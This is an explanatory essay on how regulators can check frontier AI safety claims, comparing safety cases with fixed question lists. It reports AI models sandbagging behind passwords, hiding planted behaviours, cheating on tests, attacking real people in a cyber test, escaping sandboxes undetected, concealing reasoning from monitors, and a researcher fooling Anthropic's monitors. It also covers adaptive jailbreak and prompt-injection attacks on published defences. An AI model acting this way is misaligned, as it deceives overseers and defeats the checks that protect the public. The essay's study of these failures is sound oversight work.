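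METR also drew on the work of one of its researchers, who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) says the researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. Of all METR's findings, this comes closest to exposing an unsafe system, and the researcher made it by attacking a safeguard instead of reading about it.

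The companies could not veto the industry-wide report, but any of them could have left the pilot without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Models of disclosure predict that readers can learn little from silence in this situation. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned such changes only when it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

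METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies. It avoided encouraging comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Financial auditors face a similar conflict of interest, but the law requires companies to have an audit, while AI developers can stop inviting METR.

### A gap that the reviews did not cover

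METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. If all the models were safe enough, a perfect reviewer and a reviewer who approved everything would both have done the same. These reviews therefore can't be used to estimate how often a review would stop an unsafe model. They do show that reviewers can find careless mistakes when a developer answers their questions.

An episode from August 2026 shows how much a review can leave out. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched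 the exchanges with an AI model. Its staff read the most worrying ones and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February risk report, in which it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low. METR had reviewed only the report's section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons.

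A reviewer of those sections might have missed the gap too. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs, and a developer can't tell a reviewer about a gap it doesn't know exists. A standard question asking for every route by which people reach the model, and the safeguards that run on each, could have helped, because someone at Anthropic would have had to check each route before answering. A deceptive developer could leave a route out, but for a negligent one the question might have been more useful than another review of the argument.

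Anthropic disclosed that its August 2026 risk report had no commissioned outside review when it was published. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers since April. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one.

Outsiders could still criticise the published text. Anthropic had considered eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. thezvi objected that ruling these out is little evidence against other routes, because Anthropic had planned its defences with those eight in mind. Reading the arguments made thezvi slightly less confident that the risk was low. This kind of review takes few resources and can expose weak reasoning, but it can't show whether the facts are complete.

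Developers do not always fully answer outsiders' questions either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three security incidents. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026) lists questions the company had not fully answered, including whether those were the only incidents.

### AI as author and reviewer

Anthropic had a copy of one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its August report. For the 24-minute review, Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew.

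The Next Web reports that Claude called the section it reviewed largely faithful but criticised part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Claude also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address the first two in more detail.

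Claude could compare the draft with internal records, which the reviewers of DeepMind's case could not do. Reviewers need that kind of access to find omissions. But Claude was assessing claims about Claude models, as it pointed out, and a misaligned model might hide the evidence that mattered. Anthropic also controlled the access and decided what to publish. The exercise is a promising way for an honest company to find its own mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for an outside review.

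AI can also write the safety case, and Barrett and colleagues fear that nobody at the company might understand the result. When engineers write a case themselves, vague definitions and missing steps often show reviewers what the engineers have not thought through. An AI system can fill those gaps with plausible text, so reviewers lose these clues even though the engineers understand no more than before. An AI system could easily have covered up the faults in DeepMind's definitions.

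Barrett and colleagues propose assessing understanding directly. The organisation would explain why it understands the system, its setting, the safety argument and the decision well enough. The decision-maker would then claim in writing to understand all of this, list anything they did not grasp and say whether it mattered. The evidence would include tests of whether the decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the argument, reason with it, and predict what would follow from a change.

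For Larch, an examiner might ask the executive approving the release what would happen to the argument if the practice networks turned out to be harder to attack than real ones. An executive who had only skimmed an AI-written summary would probably struggle to answer. The examiner would have to ask in person, because an AI system could write the executive's answer as easily as it could write the safety case.

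Barrett and colleagues tried the method on their Robot-Corp example and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They wrote example tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

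## What tests and red teaming add to either instrument

Most of what anyone knows about a frontier model's abilities comes from running it and recording what it does, so neither a safety case nor a question list can be much better than the tests it relies on. An executive can understand a safety case thoroughly and still approve an unsafe model if the test results behind it are misleading. An official who reads the answers to a question list can be misled in the same way.

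### Preset tests, adaptive searches and audits

In a preset test, the testers fix the tasks and the scoring before they see how the model behaves. The developer of Larch might send it 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and report the share it refuses. An outsider can run the same test to check that figure or to compare Larch with last year's model or a competitor's. But the test covers only the requests somebody thought to include, and the developer may have seen them in advance.

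In an adaptive search, testers respond to what they find, so if Larch refuses one request, they try another. Microsoft's red teamers explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that they go beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone by imitating real attacks on a complete product. A search like this can reveal a route to harm that appears in no questionnaire or safety case. But the result depends heavily on who is searching. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that those people failed in the time they had, whereas DeepMind's 50 trials put a ceiling on Gemini's likely success rate.

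An audit with internal access lets outsiders examine the model's weights, its training data, unpublished test results and the company's safeguards. They may find a fault the model never shows in ordinary use, or a bad result the developer left out. Few reviews go this far. For its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR used only the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

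Outsiders also tend to get access late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research notes that until recently it often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants "embedded evaluators" with the same access as employees, and hopes to do this work itself. It therefore has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound, because even a perfect safety case written at release would come too late if Larch caused damage during development.

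### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference adaptive testing makes by retesting 12 published defences against two kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, so that the model works against its user.

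Most of the 12 defences came with reports that almost no attacks succeeded. Developers usually tested such defences against a fixed set of known attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, only 2% of attacks had succeeded in a preset test, but 96% of the adaptive attacks did. Another defence did better than most, but 71% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded.

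Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively succeeded every time. A developer that relied on the automated search would have missed about three in ten of those weaknesses.

These results show that a defence can stop nearly every attack in a preset test and still fail almost completely against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The results don't give a pass rate for weak defences in general, because researchers seldom publish a defence that does badly in its first tests. They also don't show how a strong defence would perform, since none of the 12 was strong.

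They deliberately do not consider the resources an attack requires. They acknowledge that a filter that stops casual misuse but not a well-equipped team is still useful. A developer whose safety case covers only casual misuse could reasonably cite such a filter, but would then have to explain why its claim excludes better-equipped attackers.

If a question list asked what share of attacks succeeded, the developer would give a true and reassuring answer of 2%. Although the attacks cannot be standardised, the list's drafters could add standard questions about whether the testers knew how the defence worked, how long they had and whether they could change their approach. A reviewer of a safety case can ask the same questions without waiting for a new edition of the list. In both cases, the questions are most likely to expose a negligent developer, because testing against an old public set of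 attacks takes the least effort.

### Searching for faults that researchers planted

Neither the ALTAI pilot nor METR's reviews of Anthropic could measure how reliably they detected unsafe systems, because nobody knew which systems were unsafe. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model and asking other people to find it.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had teams search a model for an objective that the researchers had hidden in it. The teams' success varied with their access to the model's weights and training data. This is discouraging for anyone who has to judge a model from documents, because a developer that submits a questionnaire or a safety case seldom hands over the weights or training data.

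*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder version of this experiment, in which a red team of researchers prepared five models for a blue team of three or four to audit. The red team trained two models to sandbag, or hold back, in some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. With the password, these models scored at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more tasks, which confirmed that they had been holding back an ability they had. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. Marks and colleagues had not included such decoys.

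The auditors did not know which models were which. They first played a practice game with a simpler set of five models.

| | Practice game | Final game, first phase | Final game, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Main methods | Reading transcripts and varying the prompts | The same, plus measurements of activity inside the model | Further training of the models |
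| Result | Missed one of two sandbaggers | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

In the first phase of the final game, the auditors wrongly accused all three sound models and caught one of the two sandbaggers. A regulator who relied on their verdict would have approved only the other sandbagger, though with five models, chance may have played a part in the result. Measurements inside the models had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms about sound models, and the auditors found them hard to trust.

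Training the models worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A single correct example of a test task was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. A question list could require the training, and a reviewer could reject a safety case that claimed a model lacked an ability if the developer had not done it. The training may be less reliable against a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to train away.

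The red team acted much like a deceptive developer, since it chose the tests and trained the models to fool the auditors. Accidental faults may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 56 models for this purpose, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write widely varied prompts, a form of adaptive search.

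The auditors' prompts failed in the sandbagging game, but that task was different. An auditor can expose a model that flatters people by finding the right situation, whereas a model that imitates a weaker one may look the same in every conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended greatly on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from demonstrations were harder to audit than those that learned it from invented documents, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. An auditor's success rate therefore partly measures how well someone hid the fault. All 56 models have a planted fault, so results from them alone can't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

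Neither experiment gave the auditors a document to check. A fairly small extension would be for the red team to answer a question list about each model for one group of auditors, write a safety case for a second group, and give a third group only the model. This would be the first direct comparison of the two instruments on models with known faults.

### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also mislead people with accurate scores. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the Arena's organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in one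 month before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody alters a number. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had varied only by chance, the highest score would on average have been about two standard deviations above their true level. The versions presumably did differ, and releasing the best one is ordinary engineering. The score becomes misleading when readers don't know how many versions the company tested, or when the company releases a different one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, nothing guaranteed that the version on the public ranking was the one customers could use.

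Companies can also train a model on material that resembles the test. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, but they don't establish how the companies used it.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. This conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's tone more than its arithmetic. The researchers also submitted private versions of their own to measure the benefit of private testing. The organisers' policy allowed such testing, so a company that did a lot of it was not necessarily breaking a rule.

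The Arena measures what users like, not whether a model is safe, but Larch's developer could select results in the same way, by reporting only the version that failed to break into the practice networks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company may test privately at once, perhaps to three. A regulator could ask developers how many versions they tested and how each one performed. Their answers are easiest to check when an outside body runs the tests, because it has its own record of every attempt.

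### When the model recognises the test

In all of these examples, a person chose a weak test, planted a fault or selected a score. A developer can avoid all that and still get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. This evaluation awareness matters only if the model then behaves better than it would in real use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, or sandbags to hide an ability.

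The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), on 2 December. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a model takes a test for ordinary work, although a model that considers the possibility of a test may not be sure of it, and might behave the same way regardless.

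Suppose a good test passes 95% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 9.5. Now suppose half of the unsafe models detect the test and pass as often as safe ones. The share of unsafe models that pass rises to about 53%, and the multiplier falls to 1.8. If 80% of all models are safe, a model that passes has an 88% chance of being safe instead of 97%. Even if the test failed every unsafe model that did not detect it, the multiplier could not exceed 2. More tests would add little if the same models detected those too.

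A developer can truthfully answer on a question list that it tested the model thoroughly and found no problem, and it can present the same results as evidence in a safety case. If the tests missed a problem, both instruments fail in the same way. A safety case has a natural place to state this doubt, and DeepMind listed it as a defeater in its own case, but stating the doubt does not resolve it. METR was similarly unsure whether Anthropic's tests could reveal a model that was hiding its goals.

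#### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls "very tentative", that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

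In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did change its behavior, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

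The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned a test and also hinted that the test was about behaviour. If a model's guess about a test's purpose affects the result, a test with an obvious purpose will make the model look better than it is, while one that the model misreads may make it look worse. A developer would then need to know what the model thought the test was for to tell which way the result was wrong.

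Anthropic has tried to measure awareness of being tested from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how those choices changed, or whether they made the model look safer. That criticism is fair, because nobody can adjust the test results without knowing the size and direction of the effect.

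#### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading what models write as they reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS. That evidence is getting weaker. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also deliberately underperform without its written reasoning showing it.

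Newer models are also better at leaving out particular parts of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

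AISI also tested how well monitoring catches a model that tries to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can do. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. If it made an attempt in each of the others, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model's usual safeguards were off during the test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

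The result matters most for safety cases that rely on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to cause harm, because monitoring is one of the main safeguards. A developer that cited last year's detection rate for its monitor could be badly wrong about this year's model.

#### Bad results that people explain away

Evaluation awareness can also give a developer an excuse to ignore a bad result. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

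A developer could easily conclude from such a transcript that the model was only playing along. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is especially relevant to safety case writers, who already have a reason to prefer the harmless explanation.

Models can also make themselves look more capable than they are. UK AISI has found models cheating in tests of ability, and treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. A test score would have recorded only that the model failed, but the people investigating the alert learned how it had behaved, which is much more important.

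Developers add a further risk when they use a model to help test itself. IAPS notes that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used in their own evaluations. A misaligned model could sabotage those systems, and an honest developer would then unknowingly report compromised results. A standard question about test results, or a safety case based on them, would reveal this risk only if it also covered who or what had worked on the testing software.

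### What developers mean by red teaming

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed research and recent industry exercises and found serious uncertainty about what red teaming meant and what part it could play in regulation. They thought red teaming could be valuable, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises, in effect a fixed question list for red teams.

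Agreeing on a red-teaming procedure would still leave open what to attack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity and criticises AI developers for concentrating on technical flaws in models. A team with that focus might confirm that Larch refuses dangerous requests without examining what happens when a customer connects it to a payroll system.

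According to Apollo Research's (2026) summary, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now requires developers to evaluate models with high scientific and technical rigour. Developers must also draw out a model's abilities in ways that minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

These requirements answer part of the 2024 criticism, because a developer cannot satisfy them just by saying that some testing took place. It has to show that its methods were good enough, which requires an argument much like part of a safety case. Given the results of the auditing game, a developer that looked for sandbagging only by varying the prompts would have a weak claim to have minimised the risk.

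## What a regulator can check, and rules that combine the two

A rule that developers must test rigorously has little force unless a regulator can show that a developer broke it. This is easiest when the developer has given a specific answer. Suppose Larch's developer answers yes to the question "Did an outside team test the version you are releasing?" An inspector can ask for the contract, the team's report and the version number. If the team tested an earlier version, the answer is false, and a judge could see that without knowing anything about AI.

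A selective argument is harder to prosecute. Suppose the developer ran five attack tests, Larch broke into the practice network in one of them, and the safety case describes only the other four. Every sentence in the case may be true. A prosecutor would first have to learn that the fifth test took place, and then show that leaving it out misled readers about something important. The developer could reply that the test had a technical fault, and could probably find an expert who agreed.

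### What a ban on misleading statements covers

California, New York and Illinois all forbid misleading statements as well as false ones, so a half-truth may be illegal there. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as amended, before final passage), bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models. Like California's law, it exempts statements that were both reasonable and in good faith. A court can easily decide whether it was reasonable to say that an outside team had tested the released version. It would struggle to judge a claim that real networks are no easier to attack than practice ones, because experts could disagree about that in good faith.

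The Illinois ban does not mention omissions. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered only knowing omissions, according to the National Law Review, so it could have caught a developer that deliberately hid the fifth test but not one that negligently forgot it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that version. The law now prohibits false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

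A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty with a compulsory question that asks for every test and its results, as the economic models of disclosure suggest. If a developer then left the fifth test out of its answer, the regulator could prove the answer false with a single log entry.

An official who must approve a model before release can also reject an unconvincing argument without proving that the developer misled anyone. Under the three state laws, by contrast, developers publish their documents and release the model, and the state has to act afterwards if it objects. A developer therefore loses nothing by making a weak argument, as long as it isn't misleading.

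### How far spot checks reach

Inspectors seldom have time to check every answer. Suppose a list has 100 questions, the developer has answered 20 of them falsely, and an inspector checks 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are true is 80/100 × 79/99 × ... × 71/91, or about 9.5%, so the inspector will find at least one false answer about 90% of the time. If only one answer on the list is false, the chance of finding it is 10%.

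| False answers out of 100 | 10 checked | 30 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 20 | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Spot checks catch negligence more reliably than deception, because a careless team tends to make mistakes throughout a form, while a deceptive developer may need to lie in only one answer out of 100. Inspectors can improve their chances by always checking the few answers that matter most, such as whether any tester got past the safeguards, and sampling the rest. A developer that wants to hide a serious hazard then has to lie in an answer it knows inspectors will check.

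These figures assume that a check always exposes a false answer. If the developer can forge convincing records half the time, the chance of catching a single lie with 10 checks falls to 5%.

Sampling a safety case in the same way does not reveal an omission. Suppose the case for Larch contains 40 factual claims. An inspector could check all 40, find every one true and still know nothing about the fifth test, because none of the claims is about it.

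The inspector needs a different list to sample from, preferably one compiled for another purpose, such as a log of every evaluation run, bills for computing time or staff incident reports. Financial auditors do the same when they trace invoices forward to the accounts to find missing transactions. They also trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to find invented ones.

Suppose Larch's log shows 200 evaluation runs, and the inspector picks 20 at random and asks where each appears in the safety case. If the developer left 40 bad runs out of the safety case, the inspector has about a 99% chance of picking at least one. If it left out one, the chance is again 10%. The method fails if the developer kept the bad run out of the log, so the tamper-proof records in OpenAI's guidelines would be as useful to a regulator as to the company. The method also fails if a negligent developer never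 tested for the hazard, because the log would have no entry for that test.

### What the laws ask developers to write

Four sets of rules combine fixed questions with material the developer writes. California's law and the EU's rules apply now, and the other two begin to take effect in January 2027.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
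| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Fixed questions | Basic facts about a model, and four items on each serious incident | Seven basic facts about a model | The same seven facts, and details of each serious incident | Required parts of a model report, with four compulsory risks |
| Written by the developer | Safety framework and risk assessments | Safety framework and risk assessments | Safety framework and risk assessments | Risk analysis and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
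| Outside check | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Yearly independent audit | AI Office can demand documents and run tests |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws' fixed questions about models are easy to check but have almost nothing to do with safety. New York's list, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, consists of the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

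Questions about incidents are more useful. Under SB 53, a report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, and amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to require it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

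The developer writes almost everything else that bears on safety. Large developers (in Illinois, those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report the results of their risk assessments for each model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a company that already discloses this information in a system card complies with that part of SB 53. For some companies, the law therefore mainly changes the consequences of writing something false.

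### Promises a developer can't break

The Illinois framework combines the two approaches. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, security for unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer decides what to write under each heading, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

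This gives a developer a reason to promise very little. If Larch's developer promises outside testers four weeks with every new model, a breach is easier to show than if it promises to use them "where appropriate", which is hard to show it has broken. A careful company could face more legal risk than a careless one because its commitments are more specific.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. New York's bill originally included a similar requirement, but an amendment removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

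The Illinois auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Such an auditor could discover that Larch's published summary left out the fifth test. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their notes. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings, though the developer chooses the auditor.

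The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether the model is safe, so a developer that faithfully follows an undemanding framework should pass. The audit is therefore best at catching a negligent company that does not do what it said it would, and it may catch a deceptive one whose records contradict its public summaries.

The state will normally see less than the auditor does. The company must send the state a copy of the audit report but may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The act does not give the state power to test a model itself.

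### What a fine is worth

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation in any of the three states is less than one hour's revenue. If an inspector has a 10% chance of discovering a lie, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Avoiding even a short delay to a launch could be worth much more. An earlier version of California's bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis, but the expected fine would still have been at most $1 million.

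Under the EU's rules, the same developer could be fined up to $300 million, so a 10% chance of discovery would make the expected fine up to $30 million. That could deter some lies that a state fine would not. A developer caught lying may also lose customers, and regulators may check every later answer.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill tracker PolicyRisk describes the same arrangement in California. An outside tester who finds a developer's statement false therefore has to persuade the attorney general to act.

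### The EU's powers match particular gaps

In Europe, a developer that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report is closer to a safety case than anything the state laws require, but it also includes a short compulsory list of hazards.

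The AI Office has three powers that help with the problems described above. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents, which could reveal the fifth test. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself instead of relying on a test the developer designed. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market. No American state has a comparable set of powers over frontier models.

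The Code's weakness is that it lets developers be vague. Martino Lena points out that it specifies the steps at which developers must disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where the Code requires a justification, developers have some discretion over how much justification is enough. The AI Office could therefore receive a report that covers every required subject and still have to use its other powers to learn anything important.

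### Three proposals for closing the gaps

Britain has the expertise to test models, but no law guarantees that it can do so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation. The institute cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when its assessment differs from the company's. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic gave the institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

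The committee wants the government to fill ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models and stop a release. It also wants the government to define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Developers would then no longer make that choice, which DeepMind's reviewers found especially troublesome because a regulator cannot say that a safety case falls short of a standard the developer never set. The committee thinks five approaches may be necessary, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

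The British government has moved some way in this direction. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This is a principle for international talks and places no new legal duty on developers. Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU, according to Martino Lena.

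*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

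The approach is sensible if the checking happens. SB 53 requires detailed disclosure from companies but no outside audit, so it currently relies more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to become better able to carry out evaluations and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that the choice of how detailed frameworks should be will shape regulation for years. If California accepts vague frameworks at first, it may find it hard to demand specific ones later.

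Few people have the necessary expertise, so the same people tend to move between regulators and developers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves bring knowledge to the regulator but make it harder to find a reviewer with no connection to the company under review.

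Martino Lena proposes a third approach, in which the AI Office would maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where the developer must make a judgement that science alone cannot settle. Developers would explain their choice at each point, and the office could compare their answers without telling them what to choose.

One of Martino Lena's examples is how to count refusals in a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted them as successes for GPT-6 Astra, on the cautious assumption that a model that refuses a task might be able to do it. Suppose Larch is given 100 attack tasks, completes 20, fails 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 50% under OpenAI's rule, 20% if refusals count as failures, and 29% if the testers ignore them. If a score of 40% triggers extra safeguards, Larch gets them only under OpenAI's rule.

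A negligent developer may never have noticed that it made this choice, and the taxonomy would force it to notice. The taxonomy would also reveal a developer that counts refusals differently from all the others. It would help less with a deceptive developer, which could invent a respectable reason for choosing the rule that suited it. Martino Lena thinks a first version could rely on documents that developers have already published, which would keep the work modest.

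### Compulsory hazards within a free argument

The simplest combination is to let developers write their own safety case but require it to address a list of hazards, such as the EU's four compulsory risks. The list could also include hazards that developers have missed before, such as the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters did not run.

Like any compulsory question, this can prompt a negligent developer to look for a hazard, and it makes it harder for a deceptive one to stay silent. Each item should require the worst result as well as the typical one, because an average can hide the single test in which Larch broke in.

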